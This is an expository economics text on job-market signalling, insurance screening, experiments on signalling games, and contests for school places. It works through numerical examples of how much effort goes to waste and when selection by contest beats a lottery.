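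With more than two types, undefeated equilibrium often leaves several possible outcomes, and Zeng suggests a way of choosing between them. In his example, 35 per cent of workers produce 1, 20 per cent produce 2 and 45 per cent produce 3, and a unit of education costs them 1, a half and a third respectively. In one equilibrium nobody gets any education and everyone earns 2.1. In another, the middle and top types get the same level of education, just high enough to keep the bottom type out, and the three types keep 1, 1.85 and 2.13 after education costs. Only the top type prefers the second equilibrium. But once the top type has moved, an employer who sees no education expects a mixture of the other two types and pays 1.36, so the middle type follows. Zeng would therefore expect the second equilibrium, in which each top-type worker gains 0.03 but education uses up about a fifth of the workforce's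 total output.

### When employers post their terms first

In a signalling model, the applicant chooses her education first and employers respond. In a screening model, employers move first. Each posts a list of education levels with the pay for each, and the applicant picks from these offers. An employer can therefore test an unusual combination of education and pay without waiting for an applicant who has chosen an unusual level of education.

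The classic analysis is *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets* (Rothschild and Stiglitz, 1976). In the model, customers know whether their own risk of an accident is high or low, but insurers do not. If all customers hold the same policy and the insurers break even, a rival can offer slightly less cover for a lower premium. Low-risk customers switch, because they are less likely to need the missing cover, and high-risk customers stay. The rival makes a profit and the original insurers lose money, so no shared policy can last.

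The only possible equilibrium is a pair of policies. High-risk customers get full cover at a price that reflects their risk. Low-risk customers get a better rate but only partial cover, limited just enough that high-risk customers don't want it. As in the Riley outcome, the low-risk group's loss, here the missing cover, does the high-risk group no good. Rothschild and Stiglitz remarked that if high-risk customers admitted their risk, some people would be better off and nobody would be worse off.

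Even this pair may not last. In Spence's numbers, with q1 at 0.1, the offers are 1 for no education and 2 for one unit. Suppose a rival employer offers 1.8 to anyone, regardless of education. Both groups prefer this, and since they produce 1.9 on average, he makes 0.1 per worker. Competition pushes the offer up to 1.9. Another employer then offers 1.98 for 0.15 units. Able workers move because they would keep 1.905 after the cost of education, but Group I workers would keep only 1.83, so they stay. The employer paying 1.9 is left with workers who produce 1 and has to withdraw, and the market never settles.

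When Group I is more than half the population, a pooled offer that breaks even pays less than 1.5 and cannot draw able workers away, so separation lasts. The screening model therefore has no equilibrium in exactly the two-type markets where undefeated equilibrium selects pooling. Azevedo and Gottlieb (2017) contrast the "rampant multiplicity" of equilibria in Spence's model with Rothschild and Stiglitz's model, which often has none.

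The instability comes from assuming that each firm ignores how its rivals will respond. Kreps and Sobel describe two ways of dropping that assumption. Charles Wilson supposed that a firm expects rivals to withdraw offers that have started to lose money. Offering 1.98 then looks unwise, because once the 1.9 offer has gone, Group I members will take the 1.98 offer too, and the firm will be paying 1.98 for workers whose productivity averages 1.9. Pooling can therefore survive. Riley supposed that rivals can add new offers. The pooled offer of 1.8 then looks unwise, because a rival will attract its able workers, so separation survives. The choice of equilibrium, which earlier depended on assumptions about beliefs, here depends on assumptions about how competitors react. More recently, Stiglitz, Yun and Kosenko showed that an insurance equilibrium always exists if firms and customers can choose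 what to disclose about their contracts. With two types of customer, everyone holds a common policy, and high-risk customers also buy extra cover that nobody discloses.

### What people do in the laboratory

*Job-market signaling and screening* (Kübler, Müller and Normann, 2008) had 126 people at Royal Holloway, University of London, play Spence's game for money. A worker was equally likely to produce 10 or 50. Workers chose whether to get education, which cost the less productive 45 and the more productive 9, and two or three employers then bid for each worker. Each session ran for 48 rounds, with new groups every round and people taking turns as worker and employer. In half the sessions, employers posted wages before workers chose whether to get education.

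If nobody invested in education, both types would earn 30. If only the able invested, they would keep 41 and the less able would earn 10. The intuitive criterion selects this second outcome, separation. A less able worker who invested could keep at most 5, less than the 30 he would earn if nobody invested, so employers should infer that anyone who does invest is able.

The table gives the results for the final six or eight rounds. Kübler and colleagues counted an outcome as separating if a less able worker went without education and earned less than 20, or if an able worker invested in education and earned at least 40. They counted it as pooling if a worker of either type went without education and earned between 20 and 40.

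| Who moved first | Employers | Less able who invested | Able who invested | Separating outcomes | Pooling outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker | 2 | 0% | 65% | 53% | 4% |
| Worker | 3 | 8% | 83% | 54% | 18% |
| Employers | 2 | 15% | 92% | 43% | 25% |
| Employers | 3 | 0% | 62% | 39% | 50% |

When workers moved first, play matched separation a little over half the time, even on this generous definition. Less able workers learned not to invest, but many able workers didn't invest either. Educated workers earned more than the rest, but by less than the theory predicts. With three employers, pay averaged 41 for educated workers and 20 for the rest, compared with predictions of 50 and 10. Kübler and colleagues trace this to the early rounds, when some less able workers invested and employers became wary of paying much for education. Some able workers then found that investing did not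 pay and stopped. Separation was less common when employers moved first, although that version of the game has no pooling equilibrium.

This experiment cannot decide between the two refinements, because able workers do better by separating (41 against 30), so undefeated equilibrium also predicts separation. A better test is a game in which everyone would gain from pooling. Cadsby, Frank and Maksimovic (1998), in *Equilibrium dominance in experimental financial markets*, studied firms that could spend money to impress investors. They found that equilibrium dominance, the reasoning behind the intuitive criterion, often predicted badly when another equilibrium was better for everyone, which is the case Stiglitz complained about. But their subjects did not simply choose the better equilibrium either. The outcome seemed to depend on how much a valuable firm could earn if it broke away and investors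 recognised it, and investors based their bids mainly on what earlier signals had turned out to mean.

Other experiments give mixed results. Banks, Camerer and Porter, in *An Experimental Analysis of Nash Refinements in Signaling Games*, found that subjects tended to reach the more refined equilibria, including those that pass somewhat stricter tests than the intuitive criterion. Brandts and Holt (1993), in *Adjustment Patterns and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Signaling Games*, changed the payoffs without changing the set of equilibria. Players mostly reached the more refined equilibrium under some payoffs and the less refined one under others, because they had learned different things in the early rounds about what a signal meant.

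A market's history may therefore matter more than any rule about reasonable beliefs. Noise in the signal could matter too. Jeitschko and Normann (2011), in *Signaling in Deterministic and Stochastic Settings*, compared the standard game with one in which chance also affects the signal the employer sees. The noisy game has a single equilibrium, in which the types still separate but the amount of signalling depends on how common each type is. Their laboratory data supported the theory. Exam results are noisy in this way, since a strong candidate can have a bad day.

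## When places are fixed: from a threshold to a contest

Unlike Spence's employer, a school with 500 places cannot reward everyone who reaches a set level. If it promised a place to anyone who scored at least 60, and 800 people did, it would have to turn 300 of them away. It can only promise places to the 500 highest scorers. Applicants then have to guess what score they will need, which depends on how hard the others work.

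### How applicants set the cut-off

Suppose many people apply to a school that has places for half of them. A place is worth 1 to each applicant. Ability, θ, is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and each applicant knows her own. A score of t takes her t/θ in time and money, so someone with θ = 0.8 spends half as much per point as someone with θ = 0.4. The school admits people in order of score, and the lowest score that wins a place is the cut-off score.

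An applicant finds a cut-off of T worth reaching if T/θ is no more than 1, that is, if θ is at least T. At a cut-off of 0.2, 80 per cent of applicants would want to reach it, but there are places for only 50 per cent. Anyone who scored 0.21 would get in ahead of people who stopped at 0.2, so applicants would keep outdoing one another and the cut-off would rise. At 0.6 only 40 per cent would try, so some places would stay empty and an applicant with θ = 0.55 could get one with a lower score. The cut-off therefore settles at 0.5, where the number of applicants who find it worth reaching equals the number of places.

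The applicant with θ = 0.5, who only just gets in, spends the whole value of her place. An applicant with θ = 0.8 spends 0.5/0.8, or 0.625, and the most able spends 0.5. The average for admitted students is the area under the curve 0.5/θ between 0.5 and 1, divided by the half of the applicants who get in:

0.5 × (ln 1 − ln 0.5) / 0.5 = ln 2, or about 0.69.

So the students who get in spend, on average, 69 per cent of what a place is worth. If the school has places for only a quarter of the applicants, the cut-off is 0.75 and they spend 86 per cent. The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of places.

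| Places, as a share of applicants | Cut-off score | Average share of a place's value that admitted students spend | Spending per applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1 | 26% | 0.23 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 46% | 0.35 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 69% | 0.35 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 86% | 0.22 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 95% | 0.09 |

The share rises steadily as places become scarcer, but total spending does not. When only a tenth can get in, most applicants know they have no chance and spend nothing. Expanding the school from half the applicants to three quarters leaves total spending exactly where it was, because the cut-off falls but more people pay to reach it. (In real admissions, plenty of people prepare hard and then miss out. They don't in this example, because everyone can work out the cut-off in advance.)

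Like Spence's belief threshold, the cut-off is the lowest level of a signal that brings the reward. But the threshold in his example could be anywhere between 1 and 2, and it lasted because employers believed in it. The cut-off can only be 0.5, whatever the school believes about its applicants. Anyone could find it by sorting the exam papers by score and counting down to the last place. The school can't lower it by announcing an easier pass mark, because more applicants would then pass than there are places.

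An increase in applicants also affects the two differently. If twice as many people apply and the school adds no places, only a quarter of them can get in, and the cut-off rises from 0.5 to 0.75. An applicant with θ = 0.6, who would have got in before, now does not. One with θ = 0.9 still gets in, but spends 0.83 instead of 0.56. In Spence's market, doubling the number of applicants would double the number hired and leave the threshold and the wage unchanged.

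### What happens when everyone gets a tutor

Suppose tutoring halves the cost of each point, and at first only one applicant knows about it. If her θ is 0.4, reaching the cut-off of 0.5 would cost her 1.25 without a tutor, which is more than a place is worth. With a tutor it costs 0.625, so she gets in with a net gain of 0.375. If her θ is 0.8, she would get in anyway, but she still gains from hiring a tutor because it lowers her cost from 0.625 to 0.31.

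Once everyone has a tutor, a score of t costs t/(2θ), and half the applicants are willing to score 1. The cut-off therefore doubles from 0.5 to 1. The same people get in, and each bears the same cost as before, since 1/(2θ) equals 0.5/θ, so nobody has gained anything. But nobody can now do without a tutor. Without one, the applicant with θ = 0.8 would face a cost of 1.25 to score 1, and she would lose her place.

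The result depends on tutoring cutting everyone's costs in the same proportion. If only some families can get it, different people will get in. A flat fee also raises average spending. Suppose each applicant who hires a tutor pays 0.1 on top of the halved cost of each point. The applicant with θ = 0.5 then has 0.9 left to spend on studying, so the cut-off is 0.9 instead of 1. Average spending rises from 69 to 72 per cent of a place's value, because a fee that is the same for everyone replaces some studying, which costs strong applicants less.

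The New Republic's *Is the College Admissions Race Efficient?* describes a similar pattern in the United States, where the number of places at top colleges stayed largely the same over three decades while average entrance exam scores rose. The share of students taking advanced courses, which had been under 5 per cent in the early 1970s, also rose. This fits the tutoring example, but it would also fit if pupils were learning more.

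### Rat races and arms races

Economists have an older name for competition of this kind, the "rat race", but it describes something slightly different. In Akerlof's *The Economics of Caste and of the Rat Race* (1976), where the term comes from, employers make work harder than it needs to be in order to deter less able people, who find hard work more of a strain.

This example simplifies the model in *The Rat Race Revisited* (van Boxtel, 2022). A small firm of size 10 and a large firm of size 20 each have one vacancy, and there are two workers, one of ability 1 and one of ability 2. A worker produces her ability multiplied by the size of the firm, and anyone can earn 5 by working alone. The small firm hires the less able worker for 5. But it would produce 10 more with the abler worker, so it would pay her up to 15, and the large firm has to match that to hire her.

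At a wage of 15, the less able worker would apply to the large firm too. So the firm adds a task of difficulty 10, which costs a worker 10 divided by her ability. The less able worker would be left with 15 − 10 = 5, no more than he gets already, so he doesn't apply. The abler worker is left with 15 − 5 = 10. If the firm could see ability, it would pay her the same 15 and drop the task, which produces nothing, so the 5 she loses benefits nobody.

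This closely resembles signalling because it depends on hidden ability and unequal costs, but the employer moves first, as in Rothschild and Stiglitz's screening model. The waste is also in the job itself, in long hours or needless difficulty, rather than in earlier schooling. Landers, Rebitzer and Taylor (1996), in *Rat Race Redux*, applied the idea to large American law firms. Partners share the firm's income, so they want to promote people who will keep working hard. They judge this partly by the hours associates bill, so associates work too many hours. Van Boxtel mentions junior investment bankers who complained publicly about their hours. Their employers raised their pay but did not reduce the hours, which makes sense if the hours help to sort the staff.

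Robert Frank's positional arms race doesn't require hidden ability. In *Does Rising Inequality Harm the Middle Class* (2004), he gives the example of some job candidates starting to wear expensive tailored suits. The others then look worse by comparison and have to buy better suits themselves. Once everyone has, each candidate has the same chance of getting the job as before, but less money. Frank calls the harm each purchase does to the other candidates a positional externality. This can happen even if the candidates are all equally good and the interviewer infers nothing from their suits.

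Frank (2005), in *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses*, compares this with two countries deciding how much to spend on weapons. A country that falls behind its rival in weapons could lose its independence, which is worse than falling behind in living standards. Both countries therefore spend more on weapons and less on everything else, and neither becomes safer. Frank adds that an arms race requires something where rank matters less, from which people can take resources. If relative position mattered equally for weapons and living standards, there would be no arms race, because the penalty for being behind in one would offset the attraction of being ahead in the other.

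Preparing for a selective school meets that condition if families give up evenings and holidays for it. Frank's example is housing. In the United States, the quality of a local school is closely linked to local house prices, so a middle-income family that doesn't keep up with its neighbours' spending on housing may have to send its children to a below-average school. This gives the family a reason to spend more even if it envies no one. Winston (2000) argues in *The Positional Arms Race in Higher Education* that colleges compete in a similar way, because a college that wants to move up the ranking has to spend more on its students or charge them less.

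Kashdan and Klein dispute several assumptions behind Frank's broader case, including that winner-take-all markets are widespread and that leisure is much less positional than the goods he wants to tax. These objections matter a good deal for houses and cars, but less for places at a school with a fixed number of desks, where one applicant's success keeps another out. It remains open, though, how much families value the leisure they give up.

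A writer for Washington Monthly applied a similar argument by Frank and Philip Cook to American college admissions. The writer claimed that if parents stopped paying for test courses and essay coaches, and teenagers stopped spending thousands of hours on activities to fill a résumé, everyone would be better off and nobody's chances would change. This is too simple if applicants differ in ability. In the half-the-places example, removing only the tutors would save nothing, because applicants would spend just as much on studying without them. If all preparation stopped, everyone would score zero and the school would have to choose in some other way, which would change people's chances.

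The school contest therefore resembles the rat race in that applicants differ in ability and the more able find the effort easier, and the arms race in that the reward depends on rank. If employers could see ability, the rat race would end, because they would no longer need the hard tasks. A school that could see ability might stop setting exams, but if its rules still awarded places by score, applicants would still have to compete for them.

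### A ranking of schools

In most countries schools are ranked, and an applicant who misses the best school usually goes to the next one rather than to none. Olszewski and Siegel (2016), in *Pareto Improvements in the Contest for College Admissions*, model this as a contest with many students and many places of differing value. The best performer gets the best place, the next gets the second best, and so on. They point out that this is not a signalling game, because a student's reward depends on her rank and not on what colleges believe about her.

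Small contests of this kind are hard to analyse. With two applicants for one place, each has to choose their effort unpredictably, and the same effort can give them quite different chances. Large contests are simpler. If two students out of 100,000 make the same effort, their ranks can differ by at most one. Each also faces so many rivals that the rivals' unpredictable choices average out, so any given effort leads almost certainly to a particular place. In effect, each college has a known score that students need to get in. Abler students can reach any given score with less effort, so they choose colleges that require higher scores.

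Each school's cut-off has to be high enough to keep out the students just below it. Suppose a top school has places for a quarter of the earlier applicants, each worth 1. A second school has places for another quarter, each worth 0.6, and the remaining half get nothing. The second school's cut-off must make the applicant with θ = 0.5 indifferent between getting in and giving up, so it is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. The applicant with θ = 0.75 must be indifferent between the two schools. A place at the top school is worth 0.4 more to her, so she would earn up to 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.3 extra points to get it. The top school's cut-off is therefore 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6.

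If the second school improves until a place there is worth 0.8, its cut-off rises to 0.4. The top school's cut-off falls from 0.6 to 0.55, even though that school hasn't changed. Its applicants compete only with people who would otherwise go to the second school, and those people now have less to gain by moving up.

A later paper of the same title, by Krishna, Lychagin and colleagues (2025), gives a general formula. Let y(θ) be the value of the place that goes to a student of ability θ. The points she needs, measured so that each costs her 1/θ, are

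θ × y(θ) − (the area under y between 0 and θ).

For the top school in the first version of the example, with θ = 0.75, this is 0.75 − 0.25 × 0.6, or 0.6 again. If schools instead range evenly in value from 0 to 1, so that y(θ) = θ, the points come to θ² − θ²/2 = θ²/2. Earning them costs each student θ/2, half of what her place is worth.

The model simplifies a good deal. It assumes that all students rank the colleges in the same order, which Olszewski and Siegel think may be reasonable for students from the same area. It also assumes that effort determines performance without any luck, and that the burden of this effort outweighs the value of any useful learning it produces. Both papers use the model mainly to study what happens when exam authorities report scores in broader bands.

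### What determines the share that goes to waste

Waste was one half in the even ranking and 69 or 86 per cent with the single school. In *How Wasteful is Signaling?*, Frankel and Kartik (2026) set out to explain such figures. Their waste ratio divides what a person spends on the signal by what she would gain if she could prove her ability for nothing. In Spence's two-group example, an able worker gains 1 by being recognised and spends at least 0.5, so the ratio is at least a half.

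Frankel and Kartik consider people whose abilities vary continuously from zero upwards, in the equilibrium where each ability level chooses a different signal. The answer depends on two numbers. The benefit elasticity, β, is roughly the percentage by which a person's reward rises when an observer's estimate of her ability rises by 1 per cent. If β is 2, someone who seems twice as able gets four times the reward. The strain elasticity, σ, is roughly the percentage by which the strain of sending a given signal falls when ability rises by 1 per cent. If σ is 2, someone twice as able bears a quarter of the strain.

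When both elasticities are constant, the waste ratio is the same for everyone:

W = β/(β + σ).

The ratio is a half when β and σ both equal 1, as in the evenly ranked schools. If β rises to 2, so that rewards are more unequal, the ratio rises to two thirds. If β is 1 and σ is 3, it falls to a quarter, because a little signalling is then enough to deter less able people.

The proof works by adding up small steps. Write the reward as s × θ^β, where s is the size of the stakes, and the cost of a signal as D/θ^σ, where D depends only on how demanding the signal is. A person of ability t could send a slightly stronger signal and pass for someone slightly abler. Her reward would rise by s × β × t^(β−1) for each unit of extra perceived ability. To stop her, the stronger signal must cost her just as much more, so D has to rise by

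s × β × t^(β−1) × t^σ

for each unit of ability. Adding up these increases from zero to θ gives

D = s × θ^(β+σ) × β/(β + σ).

For a person of ability θ, the cost is this amount divided by θ^σ, which is s × θ^β × β/(β + σ). Her reward is s × θ^β, so the cost takes up the fraction β/(β + σ) of it. She has to signal more than everyone below her, and at each level of ability the signal must rise by enough to deter the person there from imitating those just above. She can produce the signal at a lower cost than they can, and the greater this advantage, the larger the share of her reward she keeps.

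The final ratio does not depend on how hard the signal is. If examiners double the work needed for each mark, applicants get half as many marks for the same work and end up in the same order. This is the tutoring example in reverse. The result holds even if the test becomes harder only at the top, because people care about how much work a mark takes and what it brings them, not its label. Frankel and Kartik apply this to the American SAT, which has become shorter and simpler to reduce stress, while some critics want it to be harder. Neither change would necessarily reduce the share that is wasted. A test on which able students had a larger advantage would reduce it, because it would raise σ.

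The size of the stakes doesn't affect the share either, because if every reward doubles, people spend twice as much to get it. Halving the stakes would still halve the amount spent, which is worthwhile even though the rewards halve too. A steeper reward schedule, however, raises β and with it the share. Frankel and Kartik tentatively suggest that there may be more waste of this kind in the United States than in less unequal countries such as Canada or Sweden.

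The claim about difficulty and stakes assumes that the cost of signalling splits into one part that depends on the signal and another that depends on the person. Frankel and Kartik give an example in which ability matters less at high levels of effort, as it might if the last few marks came from drill. Higher stakes then push people towards drill, and the waste ratio rises from a half towards 1. In another example, ability matters more at high levels of effort, and higher stakes lower the ratio from a half towards a third. The result may also fail if some students are better at taking tests than others of equal ability.

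The ratio has two further limits. It stays the same no matter how few people are less able, as does an able worker's spending in the least-cost equilibrium. It also counts only the applicant's own gain, so it cannot be used to judge whether the sorting is worth its cost to society.

### One place and many applicants

Frankel and Kartik let applicants compete for a fixed number of prizes, which go to those who appear most able. This is both a signalling game and a contest. In the equilibrium they study, the judge gets the same order whether ranking applicants by score or by inferred ability.

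Suppose there are N applicants for one place, with abilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. A person of ability θ wins if all the others are below her, and the chance of that is θ^(N−1). So β is N − 1. If σ is 1, as in all the school examples above, the waste ratio is

W = (N − 1)/N.

Together, two applicants can expect to spend 50 per cent of what the place is worth, ten can expect to spend 90 per cent and a hundred 99 per cent. Suppose ten applicants compete for a place worth 1. Someone with θ = 0.9 has a 39 per cent chance of winning and spends 0.35 whether she wins or not, so her expected gain is only 0.04. Someone with θ = 0.5 has a chance of about 1 in 500 and spends almost nothing.

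If we treat the contest as an auction in which everyone pays their own bid, the waste ratio equals the expected ability of the runner-up as a share of the winner's. If the winner has one rival, that rival could be anywhere below her, and on average is half as able. If she has nine, the best of them is on average 90 per cent as able. With more applicants, the runner-up is closer to the winner in ability and takes more effort to beat.

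With several identical places, the ratio rises with the number of applicants and falls with the number of places. If the number of places stays fixed while the number of similar applicants grows, the ratio approaches 100 per cent, meaning that total spending approaches the full value of the places. Each person's expected spending still shrinks towards zero, because most of them have hardly any chance of a place.

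This doesn't happen when places grow along with the field. In a country with a million applicants and half a million places, the students who get in still spend 69 per cent on average. Under Frankel and Kartik's general condition, a person's waste approaches 100 per cent only if everyone less able than she is has practically no chance compared with hers. When half the applicants get in, someone with θ = 0.6 is almost as certain of a place as someone with θ = 0.9, so the abler applicant doesn't have to beat the other and spends only 0.56.

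Luck can also reduce waste. In a type of contest introduced by the economist Gordon Tullock in 1980, more effort improves a person's chance of winning but doesn't guarantee it, much like buying more raffle tickets. Suppose N identical people each win with a probability equal to their share of the total effort, and an effort of x costs x^γ, where γ is at least 1. Together they spend (1/γ) × (N − 1)/N of the prize. If γ is 1, this is the same (N − 1)/N as before. If γ is 2, each extra hour is harder than the last, and ten people spend only 45 per cent of the prize. The total never exceeds 50 per cent, however many people compete. Steeper costs do reduce waste here, because people who cannot be sure of winning stop when the burden of another hour outweighs the small improvement in their chances. An entrance exam probably lies between the two models.

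## When is the spending excessive?

Students who win places at the selective school spend, on average, 69 per cent of what a place is worth to them. This spending is not necessarily excessive, because students may learn something useful while they prepare, and the school may do more good by teaching them than by teaching whoever else would have come. Economists call spending on a signal over-investment when it exceeds the level that maximises total benefits minus total costs for everyone concerned.

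The argument that people over-invest needs four premises:

1. The signal uses up real resources, such as years of study.
2. It adds too little to output to repay them.
3. The sorting it produces is worth less than it costs.
4. A cheaper arrangement is available.

Few people dispute that signalling uses up resources, although part of what students pay may be a transfer. Any part of a fee above the cost of teaching moves money from the student to the school without using anything up. Whether a cheaper arrangement exists depends on the remedy proposed. The remaining question is whether the signal repays its cost through its effects on output or sorting. In Spence's two-group example it does not, but only because he assumes so.

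### What identification is worth, and to whom

Stiglitz (1975), in *The Theory of "Screening," Education, and the Distribution of Income*, compared the private and social returns to identifying able workers. Suppose half of all workers produce 2 and half produce 1, and a test that costs 0.7 reveals which is which. Everyone earns 1.5 if nobody takes the test. If the able take it, they keep 1.3 and the others earn 1, so both groups lose, as in Spence's example. When the other able workers take the test, an able worker who pays 0.7 to earn 2 instead of 1 gets a private return of 43 per cent, but the gross social return is zero.

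If the test costs only 0.4, the able keep 1.6 and gain 0.1 from it, while the others lose 0.5. A ban would raise total income but leave the able slightly worse off, and nobody could compensate them, because without the test nobody would know who they were. Stiglitz concluded that the outcome with the test is efficient in the narrow sense that no feasible change would help some people without hurting others. Total income is still lower, and more unequally divided, than it would be under a ban.

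Both results assume that information about workers is useful only for setting their pay. In Spence's 1981 example, it also helps match workers to jobs, because each kind of worker does best in a different job. Suppose an able worker produces 2 in a skilled job, a less able worker produces 1 in a routine job, and either produces 0.5 in the other's job. Education costs each group the same as before, and the groups separate at 1 unit, so each able worker spends 0.5.

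If 80 per cent of workers are less able, an employer who cannot tell them apart does best to give everyone a routine job, and output averages 0.9. Signalling raises output to 1.2 and education costs 0.1 per head, which leaves 1.1, so signalling is worth its cost. If only 10 per cent are less able, the employer does best to give everyone a skilled job, and output averages 1.85. Signalling then raises output to 1.9 but costs 0.45 per head, and the workforce would be better off without it.

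Signalling can even fall short of what society needs. Spence noted that if both groups were equally productive in their proper jobs, employers would pay them the same, so nobody would buy education to show where she belonged, however much output suffered. (In practice, workers with no reason to lie could simply tell the employer.)

Stiglitz found a case in which workers spend too little on testing. Suppose half of all workers would produce 3 as technicians but only 1 in routine work. The other half produce 2.5 in routine work and nothing as technicians. A test that identifies potential technicians costs 1.5. If nobody takes it, everyone does routine work and earns the average output, 1.75. A potential technician who took the test would keep only 1.5 after paying for it, so she doesn't take it, even though moving her to a technical job would raise output by 2. She earns more in routine work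 because her more productive colleagues raise the average. If all the potential technicians took the test, average income after testing costs would rise from 1.75 to 2.

Teamwork can have the same effect. Suppose able workers produce 2 each and others produce 1, but they get in each other's way on mixed teams, which average 0.8 per worker instead of 1.5. If every able worker took a test costing 1.1, employers could form separate teams. The able would keep 0.9 and the others would earn 1, so everyone would gain. But if only one able worker took the test, that worker would still be on a mixed team and keep only about 0.2.

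The private return to being identified exceeds the social return when the worker mostly recovers pay she had been sharing with less productive colleagues. It is lower than the social return when her colleagues had been subsidising her, or when other people share the benefit of better organisation.

### A contest against a lottery

The selective school can be compared in the same way with a lottery in which nobody prepares. As before, ability θ is spread evenly from 0 to 1, there are places for half the applicants, and a score of t costs t/θ. The result depends on how much more an able student gains from a place than a weaker student does.

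If a place is worth 1 to everyone, the places are worth 0.5 per applicant. The cut-off score is again 0.5, and spending per applicant is 0.5 × ln 2, or 0.347, so the contest leaves a net benefit of 0.153 per applicant. A lottery fills the same places with no spending and leaves 0.5.

Now suppose a place is worth θ to each applicant. The applicant with θ = 0.5 only just gets in, so reaching the cut-off T must cost her the full 0.5 that a place is worth to her. That means T/0.5 = 0.5, so T = 0.25. The places are worth 0.375 in total, the area under θ between 0.5 and 1. Spending is 0.25 × ln 2, or 0.173, so the contest leaves a net value of 0.202. In a lottery, half the applicants get a place worth 0.5 on average, for a total of 0.25.

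If a place is worth θ², it is worth only 0.25 to the applicant who just gets in. The cut-off falls to 0.125, and total spending falls to 0.125 × ln 2, or 0.087. The places are worth a total of (1 − 0.125)/3, or 0.292, so the contest yields 0.205 net of spending. This time the contest does better than the lottery, which yields half of 1/3, or 0.167.

| Value of a place | Cut-off | Value of places filled by contest | Spending | Contest, net | Lottery |
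|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.347 | 0.153 | 0.5 |
| θ | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.173 | 0.202 | 0.25 |
| θ² | 0.125 | 0.292 | 0.087 | 0.205 | 0.167 |

Choosing students by score instead of by lottery adds 0.125 to the value of the places, whether a place is worth θ or θ². The contest beats the lottery only when a place is worth θ², because students then spend less on competing. Everyone admitted has to reach the same score, which depends on what a place is worth to the weakest successful applicant. A contest does well when a place is worth little to that applicant and a lot to the best students.

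Even then, most applicants would prefer the lottery. If a place is worth θ², only those with θ above 0.63 do better in the contest. If it is worth θ, the threshold is 0.71. If it is worth 1 to everyone, the contest makes everyone worse off except the most able applicant, who breaks even.

These figures count only the applicants' own gains. Suppose instead that the school trains surgeons, every applicant values a place at 1, and patients do better with abler surgeons. Applicants still spend an average of 0.347 each, because their spending depends on how much they value a place. The contest is worthwhile if better selection benefits patients by more than 0.347 per applicant.

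### How unequal people have to be

The examples so far use an even spread of ability. *The Theory of Assortative Matching Based on Costly Signals* (Hoppe, Moldovanu and Sela, 2009) examines how the answer changes with other distributions. In its model, people on two sides of a market, such as men and women or workers and firms, send costly signals and pair off by rank. A pair with qualities x and y produces x × y for each partner.

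Suppose students and schools each have qualities spread evenly from 0 to 1. If they pair off at random, each partner gets 1/4 on average, so a pair gets 1/2. If they pair off by rank, each partner gets 1/3 on average, so a pair gets 2/3. When both sides have to signal, they spend half of that 2/3 on signals, which leaves 1/3, so random pairing is better. If everyone can already see how good the schools are, only the students signal. They spend 1/6, which leaves 1/2, the same as random pairing.

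Despite that tie, pairing by rank shifts gains from students to schools. Students keep 1/6 on average, compared with 1/4 under random pairing, and the schools get the difference. A student of quality x keeps x²/2 under pairing by rank, compared with x/2 under random pairing, so every student below the very top loses. Hoppe and colleagues proved that this happens whenever one side's qualities are at least as concentrated towards the top as in an even spread, provided quality has an upper limit and the two sides are equal in number.

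Ranking works better in more unequal populations. For large markets with the same distribution on both sides, Hoppe and colleagues gave a test based on the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. If both sides signal, ranking does better than random pairing when the coefficient is above 1. If only one side signals, the coefficient must be above about 0.58, which is its value for a uniform distribution starting at zero.

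In smaller markets the shape of the ability distribution also matters, particularly its upper tail. The tail is thin if, among people above a given level of ability, the share who are only just above it rises as the level goes up. People at the top are then bunched together. If the share falls, the tail is heavy and people at the top are increasingly far apart. Hoppe and colleagues found that, with equal numbers on each side, random pairing is better when both sides have thin tails. When both have heavy tails, pairing by rank is better, even after subtracting what people spend on signals. A person must spend most of the gain from outranking a close rival, whereas someone far ahead of the rest can outrank them and keep much of the gain.

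Xiao reached a similar result for positional goods, counting only the people who compete for them. In this model, people differ in how much they value rank, which runs from 0 to 1. Giving everyone the same rank is best when the distribution of these values has a thin upper tail, and ranking everyone separately is best when the tail is heavy. If the tail is heavy only at the top, it is best to give everyone below some level the same rank and rank the rest separately.

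Suppose the value people place on rank is heavy-tailed, with a share 1/(1 + x/2)² of people valuing it at more than x. The average value is then 2, and the average benefit is 1 if everyone has the middle rank. A full ranking raises the average benefit to 1.67 before costs, but people spend an average of 0.33 to obtain it, which leaves 1.33. Ranking therefore increases the total, but only the quarter of people who value rank at more than 2 gain from it, and the rest are worse off.

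Xiao applies the result to schools, where abler students find effort easier, by giving those students less weight in the distribution. Xiao then suggests that a few superstars could justify strict selection. That is doubtful if all applicants value rank equally. The total value of the places is then the same however the school allocates them, so any effort spent competing is a loss and the lottery is better, whatever the shape of the ability distribution's tail. Superstars strengthen the case for selection if they get more out of the best places than others would, or if other people benefit when superstars get those places.

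Frankel and Kartik give a reason why abler people might get more out of being identified. In their labour market, a firm decides after hiring how much to invest in equipment for each worker, and the investment yields more with an abler one. If firms cannot tell workers apart, they invest the same in all of them, which is too little for the best and too much for the rest. Separation is better than pooling when

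σ/(β + σ) > (average ability)^β / (average of ability^β).

The left side is the share of the gains that workers keep after signalling, which depends on how steeply rewards rise with ability (β) and how steeply signalling costs fall with it (σ). The right side is the share of the gains that firms can still achieve without any information. If β is 2, the coefficient of variation of ability must be more than √(2/σ). When someone twice as able bears half the signalling cost (σ = 1), it must be more than 1.41, which requires a workforce with very unequal ability. If ability is spread evenly from zero, separation yields more than having no information only if σ is more than 6, meaning that someone twice as able bears less than a sixty-fourth of the cost.

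This test is much harder to meet than the one for the school, although the contest for school places was also the better option when gains rose with the square of ability. The school only has to divide applicants into two groups, whereas every worker in the labour market has to outdo everyone slightly less able. When σ is 1, that competition uses up two thirds of the gains.

A higher σ always favours separation. A higher β has two opposing effects, since it makes people signal more but also makes the information more valuable. We cannot tell from exam marks which side of the line a real population is on, because examiners choose the scale. The relevant inequality is in what people would do with a better place or job.

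### Schooling that also teaches

The other disputed premise is that the signal adds too little to output. Suppose y units of schooling raise a less able worker's output to 1 + y and an able worker's to 2(1 + y). That schooling costs them y² and y²/2 respectively. If employers could see ability, the less able worker would choose 0.5 units and keep 1.25 after paying for it. The able worker would choose 2 units, produce 6, spend 2 and keep 4.

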